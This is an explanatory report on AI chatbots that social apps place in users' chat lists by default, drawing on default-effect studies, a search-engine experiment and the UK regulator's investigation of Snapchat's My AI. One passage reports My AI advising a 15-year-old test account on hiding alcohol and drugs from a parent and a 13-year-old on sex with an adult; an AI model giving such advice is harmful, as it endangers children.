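# AI assistants built into social apps by default, and what this means for young users

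## What it means to build an assistant into a social app by default

An AI assistant is a chatbot that answers questions and holds conversations using a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A built-in assistant is one inside an app that people installed for another purpose, usually to message friends or look at their posts. Snapchat added one in 2023, and WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and X now have them too. The companies that run these apps, the operators, decide where the assistant appears and how it behaves. Most of the apps admit users from the age of 13, so many minors (people under 18) encounter the assistants.

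A default is what happens if the user does nothing. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out feature stays on until the user turns it off. An active choice design has no default, so the user must pick an option before continuing.

When an assistant is built into a social app by default, users can find it among their conversations without having looked for it. For example, a 14-year-old opens a messaging app after school and sees conversations with a best friend, the class group, a football team and a parent. Above them is the operator's chatbot, with a name and a small round picture like the others. The 14-year-old may not have known it was coming. Snapchat's My AI took this position when it launched.

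People who seek out a chatbot have heard about it, gone to a website or installed an app, perhaps made an account, and arrived with something to ask. Each step loses some of the people who were not interested, so the users who remain are a self-selected group. When the assistant is in the chat list, everyone who messages friends sees it. Research on people who chose a chatbot therefore cannot simply be applied to people who found one in their messages, because the two groups differ before they start using it.

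### Five things an operator presets

"Built in by default" sounds like one switch. In practice the operator makes at least five separate decisions.

Building an assistant into an app by default can mean that users cannot remove it. In April 2025 the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* described a blue circle in the corner of the Chats screen that opens Meta AI, the assistant made by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", while users complained that they could not get rid of it. Both were right, because users can ignore Meta AI but cannot remove the circle. A default in the strict sense can be changed, so the assistant is closer to a permanent feature. WhatsApp compared it to Channels and Status, two other parts of the app that users cannot remove.

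Giving an assistant a prominent position on a small screen usually displaces something else. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out Meta AI tab to centralize AI powered tools* describes a 2026 test version for iPhones in which Meta AI gets its own tab and the Communities tab disappears, leaving communities reachable through the Chats tab. An assistant's position can also vary from user to user. According to Social Media Today, Snapchat considered unpinning My AI for people who do not use it.

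The operator also decides whether the assistant waits for the user or appears without being asked, either by starting a conversation or by showing up in search. WhatsApp's search bar reads "Ask Meta AI or Search", so a person looking for an old message types into a box that also takes questions for the chatbot. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, explains in *What is Meta AI in WhatsApp* that people can also bring Meta AI into an existing group conversation, so one member can introduce it to everyone else in the group.

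The operator also chooses whether it uses chats with the assistant to train future models or select advertisements, and whether the user has to agree first. WhatsApp encrypts ordinary chats end to end, so only the people in them can read them. The digital-rights group EFF points out that a question put to Meta AI inside such a chat is not protected this way, and that Meta can use it for training. A setting named Advanced Chat Privacy gives some control, but it is off by default and users must turn it on for each chat.

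Hiding an assistant, blocking it and removing it are different things. According to Techpoint Africa's guide, ordinary Snapchat users can unpin My AI or clear it from the chat feed but cannot disable it. On WhatsApp, heise online reported in *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*, Advanced Chat Privacy lets users block the assistant within a particular conversation, but the assistant's ring stays on the start page. A teenager who unpins an assistant has therefore only changed its position in the app, and the rules for its data remain the same.

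### Three ways a default can work

*Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes psychologists' three main explanations for why people tend to keep preset options. The simplest is effort, since changing a setting takes both taps and thought about what one wants. The second is implied endorsement, which means that people read the preset as a recommendation because its designer presumably had a reason for choosing it. The third, the reference-point explanation, draws on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. People treat the preset option as something they already have and judge the alternatives by what they would have to give up.

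Dinner and colleagues then tried to separate the three explanations. They asked adults to imagine that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted either cheap, inefficient light bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and would swap them at no cost. The 190 people in the analysis wrote down their thoughts, chose a bulb, and rated how much ease, the contractor's apparent wishes and other people's likely choices had influenced them. People were more likely to choose a bulb if it was already installed. Their ratings for ease and advice did not predict who kept the installed bulb, but their written thoughts did. They listed more points in its favour, and listed them earlier, and this difference statistically accounted for the default's effect. The result supports the reference-point explanation, but it is much weaker evidence against the effort explanation, because an imaginary free swap takes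 hardly any effort.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results, and two coders rated how strongly each study's design triggered each mechanism. Defaults worked better where they looked like advice or like the status quo, but the ease of keeping the default made no measurable difference. The researchers urge caution about that last result, because experiments seldom make it hard to leave the default and institutions sometimes do. Chile once replaced the tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. An app that keeps a control several menus deep is closer to the Chilean case than to most of the experiments.

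*Default as advice?*, an online study of Dutch pension decisions with 1,076 participants, tested how much of a default's effect comes from implied advice. Preselecting an option moved choices by 19 to 28 percentage points, and by 11 to 22 points when the researchers removed the suggestion of advice. Advice was therefore part of the effect, and probably the smaller part. A preprint, *Why Default Nudges Work*, tested all three mechanisms in a randomised online experiment and found that the reference point drove the effect. The mix of mechanisms evidently depends on the setting, and neither experiment involved decisions about chatbots.

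### Why they might weigh more on a 14-year-old

Little of this evidence concerns young people. Dinner and colleagues studied participants aged 18 to 65 and found that age made no significant difference to who kept the default. Nolte and Loeckenhoff (2021) examined the effect of age directly in *Is Susceptibility to Default Effects Associated with Age?*, but they were mainly interested in older people, and their participants' mean age was about 50. Claims about teenagers rest on small observational studies and a good deal of reasonable guesswork.

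*Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teenagers aged 14 to 17 attempted privacy and safety tasks, such as making an account private or deleting it, on apps they already used. Most of their attempts took more steps than the shortest route, which the study had first recorded for each setting on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. The tasks therefore took real effort, but whether they take more at 14 than at 40 is conjecture, because the study compared the teenagers with experts who knew the way, not with ordinary adults. A teenager who spends hours a day in an app may well get through its menus faster than a parent.

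The evidence that implied advice influences young people is a little better. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in similar sessions that teenagers often left dense or unclear settings as they were and treated the platform as the authority on what protection should look like. Some even took extra steps in a process as a sign that it was safe or legitimate. This comes close to directly observing people read advice into a design, but the study again had 11 participants, with no adults for comparison, and none of the tasks involved an assistant. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a broader claim in *Default settings*, a chapter of its code for online services that children use. It tells operators that many children accept whatever defaults they get and never change them, but cites no study for this.

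There is evidence that young people often recognise manipulative designs but do not reliably refuse them. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Doublet and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 406 people in which younger respondents in particular often recognised such designs but were unsure what harm they might do them. In studies reviewed in *Available but Not Usable* (Dong and colleagues), children recognised manipulative designs and complied anyway, and adolescents accepted them when a platform seemed to offer no real alternative.

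The reference point is the most speculative part of the argument, and also the part where age could matter most. An adult who has used WhatsApp for ten years remembers it without the assistant's blue circle, so removing the assistant would be a return to normal. The complaints the BBC collected in 2025 fit this pattern. Someone who opens a first account at 13 has never seen the app without an assistant, so turning it off would mean losing part of the app as they know it. Months of saved conversations would make that loss more concrete. No experiment has tested this with teenagers and built-in assistants.

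### Dark patterns and the "Imposing AI" study

Dark patterns, also called deceptive patterns, are interfaces that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that lead people into things they never intended, such as a purchase or a subscription. A preset option is not necessarily a dark pattern. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) gives "Good Defaults" as a well-known example of an ordinary design pattern, and distinguishes deceptive design from merely poor design by whether it deliberately favours the company at the user's expense. But preselected defaults also appear in catalogues of dark patterns. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), a study of car touchscreens, lists them under "interface interference".

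*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) is the closest study of AI features in these terms. For four months from September 2024, the researchers collected screenshots of new AI features in software that had previously worked without generative AI. They drew on their own apps, colleagues, friends and family, and open calls on the social network Mastodon, and ended with 90 screenshots from 53 interfaces, including Snapchat, Instagram and WhatsApp. They grouped the examples by strategy, using working tags such as "takes up space" and "unremovable", and then matched the groups to an existing catalogue of dark patterns.

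They found two broad strategies. One pushes AI features forward at the expense of everything else on the screen, and it takes four forms:

- AI features get the most visible places and the brightest icons, and several buttons where other features have one.
- AI features enjoy privileges that similar items lack. In messaging apps the assistant looks like a contact, with the same interface elements as a friend, and on Snapchat it kept its place at the top while neglected conversations with friends sank down the list.
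- They get in the way of other uses, through banners that need a click to dismiss or shortcuts that are easy to trigger by mistake.
- They come switched on. The sports app Strava added AI comments to people's activities with no means of turning them off, and where apps did allow a refusal, the button often read "maybe later" or "ignore for the moment", so that a user could postpone the feature but seldom decline it for good.

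The other strategy uses the interface's design to shape how people see the technology. Spark icons and purple gradients present AI as magic, while human names and offers of help present it as a tireless assistant. Beignon and colleagues argue that both images hide technical weaknesses and shift the blame for bad results onto users for supposedly asking the wrong way.

The researchers searched for cases of these designs and found them in some of the most widely used apps. They give no counts or percentages because the collection is not representative, so it cannot show how common the designs are. It also cannot show whether the designs changed what anyone did, and the researchers leave users' reactions to later work. Their own concern was the environmental cost of AI, and they did not examine teenagers. They do not claim that designers meant harm. They ask whom a design benefits, which is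 a looser test than intent, and they concede that the features fit Brignull's definition of dark patterns badly, since people know they are using AI and suffer no immediate damage. Their objection is to enforced adoption. Few of the cases count as dark patterns if the term requires deception, but many do if the test is only whose interests the design serves.

### Exposure, use and reliance

Exposure, use and reliance need to be kept separate in any statistics about these assistants. Exposure means seeing the assistant, use means sending it messages, and reliance means habitually turning to it in place of one's own effort or other people.

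When an operator puts an assistant in every account and offers no way to remove it, nearly all users are exposed to it, so the exposure figure reflects the operator's decision more than users' interest. Fewer people use the assistant, and their use varies. Beignon and colleagues note that prominent placement may lead people with no interest in AI to click out of curiosity or by mistake, and a count of people who have ever sent a message does not distinguish them from someone who writes every night. Such a count also cannot show how much people rely on the assistant, because wide use may be shallow, and a small group of users may include a few who depend on it heavily.

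Figures for one kind of chatbot also get applied to another. *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, published by the Dutch campaign group SOMI in October 2026, opens with a 13-year-old confiding in My AI, then cites a Dutch survey in which 23% of AI users said they sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. The survey covered chatbots in general and people aged 16 to 34, most of them adults. Its finding is about use, and perhaps some reliance, and it gives no figure for 13-year-olds or for assistants built into apps.

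To measure how much reliance a preset assistant causes, researchers need to compare similar groups of teenagers, one with the assistant preset on and the other with it preset off. Suppose 100 teenagers use an app with a preset assistant, 40 of them write to it, and 5 come to rely on it. If only 15 would have turned it on had it been opt-in, the other 25 are default-induced users, people who use the assistant only because it was preset. The default has raised use from 15 to 40, but its effect on reliance is still unknown. All 5 who rely on the assistant might be among the 15 who wanted it anyway, in which case the preset created no reliance, or all 5 might be among the 25, in which case it created all of it.

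## Experiments on defaults: how far a preset option changes behaviour

Researchers measure the effect of a default by comparing an opt-out group with a similar opt-in group. They have done this for purchases, health care, donations and search engines. In studies of US workplace pensions, they have followed people for years and can see whether the effect lasts.

### Pensions, where the gap narrows

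Many US employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k). Employees pay in part of their salary, and the employer often adds money. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up themselves. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everyone up at a preset contribution rate and lets them opt out.

Madrian and Shea (2001) studied one large company that adopted automatic enrolment in its retirement savings plan. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that fifteen months later, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among newly hired employees and by 11 points across the company. New hires, like 13-year-olds opening a first account, encounter the preset option before they have formed any habit.

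These effects are so large partly because many people want to save but do not get round to it. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, cites a 2001 survey at a large employer in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Automatic enrolment therefore helps many people do something they already wanted to do, but the same can't be assumed of a chatbot in a messaging app.

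Later research followed employees for longer. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2019) put participation after one year at about 50% where employees had to opt in and above 90% where employers enrolled them. The published version (Choukhmane, 2025), which used data from more than 100 US plans and a representative UK panel, again found large gains at 12 months, but by 36 months they had shrunk and the average increase in savings was modest. Automatic enrolment still made savings less unequal. Choukhmane could reproduce the pattern with a model in which the effort of changing pension arrangements is equivalent to losing about $250, less than previous estimates.

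Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, calculated how much extra saving remains after people change jobs, withdraw money or catch up. They studied nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to people hired from a certain date, so the researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the following year with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same savings by the end of the job.

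Automatic enrolment produces an average gain of 2.6% of income when calculated in the style of the early studies, but 0.6% in the full calculation. Employees who had to opt in raised their contributions faster than those their employer had enrolled, closing much of the gap. Many employees also left before they were fully entitled to the employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

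The automatic yearly increases were also less popular than earlier work suggested. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An earlier estimate put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase took effect. Some people evidently refuse a default only when it begins to affect them. The exact figures could change, because nine firms are a small sample and about 60% of employees still accepted the increases after three years in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

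A default can have a large effect even when most people reject it. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, examined Germany's introduction of automatic enrolment in the public pension for low-income employees. The change raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most employees opted out. The effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled, and weaker where the options were simple and leaving was easy.

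These results apply only partly to assistants. Under a pension default, money leaves the employee's salary each month without any action on their part, whereas a user still has to write to a preset assistant. Pension figures are therefore a better guide to how many people will leave an assistant in place than to how many will use it. The comparison is closer for data settings, such as permission to train models on chats, because these also take effect without any action by the user. For both pensions and assistants, the measured effect depends on timing, because people without the default may opt in later. If many teenagers would have turned the assistant on within a year anyway, a comparison made in the first month would exaggerate how much use the default created.

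### The average effect, and how to read it

Jachimowicz and colleagues drew their 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with a total of 73,675 participants. The smallest set had 51 people and the largest 41,952. They included only studies that compared opt-in with opt-out, so their average does not cover active choice.

The studies measured different things, such as money donated or a yes-or-no decision, so the researchers put the results on a common scale, Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If people donate an average of £10 under opt-in and £14 under opt-out, and the standard deviation is £8, then d is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

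For yes-or-no decisions, d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ is the share of people choosing the option under opt-out and p₂ the share under opt-in. The same d means a different number of percentage points depending on the opt-in share. A d of 0.68 would raise a share of 50% to about 81%, a share of 20% to about 52%, and a share of 5% to about 29%.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had an average effect size of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 sets of results with a yes-or-no outcome, presetting an option raised the share of people who chose it by 27 percentage points on average.

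Results varied widely around the average. The default had a statistically significant positive effect in 46 sets of results, no significant effect in ten, and a significant negative effect in two, where fewer people took the option when it was preset. Chance accounted for about 2% of the variation, and the rest reflected real differences between studies. Someone who presets a new option therefore cannot count on a 27-point increase.

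Defaults also had stronger effects on decisions about buying products or services and weaker effects on environmental decisions. A free chatbot inside a free app is more like a product than an environmental choice, but users don't buy it, so this is weak evidence that making an assistant the default would have a strong effect. The effect of defaults did not differ measurably between laboratory and field studies, or between defaults shown online and offline.

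Time pressure may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* describes four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly and a trivial one or none when they took longer. A user who dismisses a pop-up to read a friend's message decides quickly, but if the assistant stays in the chat list for months, that user has many later chances to reconsider.

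### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a technique that changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. Other nudges include reminders, clearer labels and letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Researchers disagree about whether nudges work at all, which affects how far to trust the average effect measured for defaults.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. The average effect size was d = 0.45, or 0.43 after a correction to the data. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62 before the correction. Effects did not differ statistically significantly between studies of adults and studies of children and adolescents. This is some evidence that nudges in general work on young people, but the comparison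 did not isolate defaults, and the two groups may still respond differently.

The difficulty is publication bias. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its effect looks large, and significant results are more likely to be published, so small published studies tend to overstate effects. Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in their data. They calculated that the true average would be 0.31 under moderate bias and 0.08 (also from the corrected data) under severe bias, but kept the unadjusted average as their headline figure.

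Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining many statistical models of how results go missing, giving more weight to those that fit best. The estimated average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 overall, from 0.25 to zero for nudges that supply information, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for nudges that help people carry out their intentions.

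Defaults belong to a third category, "structure", which covers changes to how options are arranged. Its average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of plausible values from 0.00 to 0.43. The average was 0.23 when the researchers kept only the most precise estimate from each study. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this category undecided. They did not publish a separate estimate for defaults, so we cannot tell from their article how much of the 0.62 remains.

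A second reply is more favourable to defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, corrected the same data in three ways and obtained averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They nevertheless named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception depends on how well that earlier analysis dealt with publication bias.

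Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for publication bias using trim and fill, a method that uses asymmetry in the published studies to estimate which ones are missing. It suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied the same method to the nudge data as a whole, the average fell to 0.08. The contrast is a point in favour of defaults, but trim and fill is fairly crude, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urged caution because the default studies differ so much from one another.

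An average effect near zero does not necessarily mean that nudges do nothing. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The published results would look much the same if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, and the models cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

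Replication Index then estimates the average among the positive effects alone, which is 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model. That answers a narrower question, since an average of positive numbers is always positive. Maier and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some nudges may work well even where the average nudge does not, because they found real variation between studies almost everywhere they looked. Replication Index also shows that the effect size d can be misleading. One study of cafeteria portions had a d of 3.08 because everyone who finished a dish received the same score, which reduced the standard deviation. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

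The broader literature on changing behaviour has a similar problem. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

The evidence for defaults has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for other nudges, but the size of their effect is less certain than the figure of 0.68 implies. The strongest evidence that defaults work comes from the pension studies rather than the averages. Those studies use the payroll decisions of tens of thousands of people, so selective publication of small experiments could not have produced their results.

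### Changing the default search engine

The closest analogue to a built-in assistant is the preset search engine, which has been studied in a field experiment. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tracked what people did on their own computers for two months. The Chrome browser comes with Google as its search engine, and Microsoft's Edge comes with Bing. Google has about 90% of the world search market, and the researchers wanted to know how much of that share is due to defaults.

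They recruited US adults through an online survey panel in spring 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that logged their searches, and 1,461 of them kept it until the end. About 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers assigned these Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | About 1% |
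| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | About 40% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |

Active choice led few people to switch search engines. When the researchers asked Google users to choose and helped them through the menus, only 1.2% chose Bing. Among the smaller number of Bing users, 14% chose Google. The most likely explanation is that most Google users were content with Google, while some Bing users had never got round to changing a default they did not want.

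The changed default had a far larger effect. In that group, 81% of people took the $10. Bing's share of the whole group's searches was 73% during the two paid days, 50% a week after the start and 44% after two weeks, and it settled at about 40% after four. When the researchers asked people who were still using Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. A preset can therefore keep people using a product through inattention and also change what they like, and usage figures alone are not enough to tell the two effects apart.

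The paid trial isolates the change in how much people liked Bing, because everyone had to choose again after the two weeks. Of the Google users who had switched for $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing. Of those who stayed, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The difference between this group's 22% and the changed-default group's 40% is partly because more people will switch for two days than for two weeks. Among people who took the offers, the final shares were closer, at roughly 35% and 46%. The remaining gap roughly measures how many people stay with a default only because nobody asks them to choose again.

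In the group offered $1, Bing got 31% of searches during the trial, so many people barely cared which engine they used. Others cared a great deal, and Google kept about a quarter of searches even when the offer was $25. Defaults have the most influence on people with weak preferences, and many teenagers may well have weak preferences about a chatbot they did not ask for.

The fact that people stay with a preset is poor evidence of its quality. For some participants in the paid trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the worst first. They rated Bing lower than other participants did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall is too small to distinguish from chance, although a fall of up to 9 points is also consistent with the data.

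Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of users' choices to these results. They estimated that switching was almost no trouble, but that 34% of users were permanently inattentive, meaning that they keep whatever default they have. In their simulations of several policies, showing every Chrome user a choice screen would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many would be stuck with an engine they liked less. Making Bing the default and asking people to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

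An operator could likewise preset an assistant and ask after a few weeks whether the user wants to keep it. People who had never got round to turning it off could then do so. This would not satisfy a regulator who objects to the trial period itself, since a 13-year-old would already have used the chatbot for weeks before being asked.

The experiment is only a limited guide to assistants. A browser needs a search engine, so people who do nothing still use the default, whereas people who do nothing about an assistant never write to it. Participants in the changed-default group also agreed to the switch and were paid for it, while Snapchat and WhatsApp users found an assistant already in the app. The researchers covered only desktop computers and note that switching may be harder on phones. Participants rated Bing's AI chat more highly after using Bing for two weeks, but they also rated most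 of its other features more highly, and the researchers did not vary whether the AI chat was available. All participants were at least 18, so the experiment did not directly measure how a preset affects minors.

### A worked example: 1,000 users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator randomly divides similar users into an opt-in group and an opt-out group of 1,000 each. In the opt-in group, 200 people (20%) turn the assistant on and use it. In the opt-out group, 600 (60%) leave it on and use it. The difference of 400 is the number of default-induced users, two thirds of everyone using the assistant in the opt-out group.

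The operator can count the users who have the assistant only because of the default, but it cannot identify them, because any one of the 600 might be among the 200 who would have turned it on anyway. The figure of 400 also assumes that everyone willing to opt in would keep a preset assistant. If 30 of those 200 resented the preset and turned it off, only 170 of the 600 would have opted in, and the default would account for the other 430.

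A rise from 20% to 60% corresponds to a d of about 0.84, somewhat above the average for defaults. Starting from the same 20%, the published averages would give very different results:

| Assumed effect of the default | Users in the opt-out group | Default-induced users |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.12 (Maier and colleagues, all "structure" nudges) | 250 | 50 |
| d = 0.23 (Maier and colleagues, most precise estimates only) | 300 | 100 |
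| d = 0.68 (Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults) | 520 | 320 |
| Invented example | 600 | 400 |

None of these averages comes from studies of assistants, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on which average a person trusts. The answer also depends on when the operator counts users. Suppose that after a year 350 people in the opt-in group have turned the assistant on, much as some savers join a pension late, while 50 people in the opt-out group have tired of it and stopped using it. The opt-in group now has 350 users and the opt-out group has 550, so the number of default-induced users has fallen from 400 to 200.

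## Snapchat's My AI: a chatbot placed above friends

Snapchat's My AI is the closest real case to the 1,000-user example. Snap, Snapchat's owner, first offered the chatbot as part of a paid subscription and seven weeks later put it in every account. The launch was not an experiment, because users weren't assigned at random and the price changed along with the default. But the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, investigated it and published the share of teenagers among users at each stage.

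### From paid extra to preset

Snap began to consider a chatbot in January 2023, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). It released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid tier, on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. The US state of Utah, which later sued Snap, dates the launch to May 2023. The April date is more reliable because the ICO met Snap on 20 April and recorded that the full release had happened the day before.

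Snap told the ICO that it sometimes gives new features to subscribers first, to see how its most engaged users receive them. The trial of My AI quickly turned up problems. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* says that a Washington Post columnist set up accounts with listed ages of 13 and 15 in March 2023. My AI advised the 15-year-old's account on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent, and the 13-year-old's on having sex with an adult. Snap released the chatbot to everyone about five weeks after the columnist's article appeared.

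Non-subscribers found My AI at the top of their chat feed and could not remove it. Snap designed it to feel like a contact. Users could rename it and write a personality for it, and an internal document from April 2023 describes it as an "AI best friend".

Snap nevertheless told the ICO that My AI was "off by default", meaning that Snap collects data only once a user interacts with the chatbot. Utah alleges that Snap enabled it automatically for everyone. Both descriptions can be true, because Snap preset the chatbot's presence and position but left the first message to the user. Snap's risk assessment listed the risk that non-subscribers, who could not remove My AI from the top of the feed, might wrongly assume that Snap was processing their data for it even if they didn't use it.

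### What happens to a message

My AI runs on a language model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, so a message to it leaves Snap's own systems. The ICO pieced together the route largely from Snap's letters and risk assessments:

1. The user sends text, a picture or a voice note. The first time, a notice about the chatbot appears.
2. Snap combines the message with some of the user's earlier messages to My AI and short summaries of past conversations, which Snap calls "Memories". It adds any personality the user has written for the chatbot, whether the user is under 18, and the user's city or region if the user has given Snapchat access to their location.
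3. Snap adds its own instructions on how My AI should answer, and sends everything to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI's model generates a reply and returns it to Snap.
5. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms. If the reply contains one of them, the user gets an error message instead. Questions on certain sensitive subjects bring up vetted information and self-help resources, and Snap scans pictures for unsuitable content.

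Snap also looks for signs that the user wants to buy something. If it finds them, it sends the query to Microsoft, which supplies an ad for the reply.

The age bracket is a coarse safeguard. Snap uses the lower of a user's declared and inferred ages, but it tells My AI only that the user is under 18, so the chatbot cannot distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old. The list of forbidden terms can miss bad advice that contains none of them. Much therefore depends on the instructions in the third step and on how reliably OpenAI's model follows them.

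Snapchat normally deletes messages between friends once the recipient has viewed them, a policy Snap sums up as "Delete is our default". But Snap keeps the text and pictures in a My AI conversation until the user deletes them or closes the account, and it keeps technical details such as the time and IP address for 180 days. A teenager used to disappearing chats could easily assume that conversations with My AI disappear too, especially since both appear in the same list.

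### Who chose it and who was reached

The ICO blacked out the numbers of users in its published decision but left in the approximate percentages aged 13 to 17:

| UK group | When | How Snap counted | Aged 13 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat+ subscribers | March 2023 | Daily users | 25.5% |
| My AI users, while it was a paid extra | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | Daily users | 35.5% |
| My AI users, in the month of full release | April 2023 | Monthly users | 13% |
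| All Snapchat users | Reported in May 2024 | Daily users | 14.5% |

Teenagers made up 25.5% of subscribers but, according to the ICO, 35.5% of the people who used My AI on an average day. Dividing each group's share of users by its share of subscribers gives 1.39 for teenagers (35.5 / 25.5) and 0.87 for adults (64.5 / 74.5). A teenage subscriber was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as an adult one to use My AI on a given day.

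Young Snapchat users were also more likely to subscribe. If teenagers made up 14.5% of Snapchat's users in 2023, as they did a year later, teenage users were about twice as likely as adult users to subscribe. Teenagers were therefore overrepresented among My AI's users in its first weeks, both because they were more likely to use Snapchat and because those who did were more likely to subscribe.

After the full release, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.9, so teenagers were slightly less likely than adults to use My AI, and its users roughly resembled Snapchat's users in general. This is what one would expect if people who pay for new features are younger than average, while a default feature reaches everyone. It also suggests that many of the new users would not have sought out the chatbot, and that most of them were adults.

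Teenagers can make up a smaller share of My AI's users even as more of them use it. If 10,000 people used the paid version and 35.5% were teenagers, that would be 3,550 teenagers. If a million people used the free version and 13% were teenagers, that would be 130,000. These user totals are invented, but the ICO records that the number of 13- to 17-year-olds using My AI each day rose between March and September 2023.

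The comparison's main weakness is that the percentages from before and after the release measure different things. A monthly count includes everyone who wrote to My AI even once, while a daily count gives more weight to people who write often. If 100 teenagers write to a chatbot every day and 300 adults each write once a month, teenagers are 25% of monthly users. But an average day has 100 teenage users and 10 adult users, so teenagers are 91% of daily users. This difference could explain part of the fall from 35.5% to 13%.

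The April figure also covers only twelve days of general availability, when many people were probably trying the chatbot out of curiosity, and it includes the subscribers who already had it. The 14.5% comes from a letter written a year later. If teenagers open Snapchat more often than adults, their share of its monthly users is below 14.5%, and the small gap between 13% and 14.5% could disappear or reverse. My AI also became free when it became preset, and some new users may have started using it for that reason, although the effects of the two changes are hard to separate for a chatbot already in the chat list.

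The best comparison for the 35.5% would be the teenage share of My AI's daily users some months after the release. Snap gave the ICO that figure for September 2023, but the ICO redacted it.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveyed children for its 2023 *Online Nation* report and found that 51% of internet users aged 7 to 17 had used My AI, more than had used any other generative AI tool. About a quarter had used ChatGPT (34% of boys and 14% of girls), although it had been available for nearly five months longer. Among people aged 16 and over, ChatGPT was the most used.

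The gap fits the idea that a chatbot in the chat list reaches young people who would not have looked for one. The survey cannot confirm this, because Snapchat is so popular at that age that an opt-in chatbot might also have done well there. Those who reported using My AI may also have sent it only one message. The age range includes children under 13, whom Snapchat does not admit, so some respondents were either on the app too young or using someone else's account. The figures come from the first months of consumer chatbots and are a poor guide to use today.

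Microsoft, Snap's advertising partner, estimated in September 2023 that 150 million people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages, an average of about 67 each. The average does not show how many people wrote often.

### The UK investigation

UK law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment must describe what the company will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains after those measures, the company must consult the ICO before it starts.

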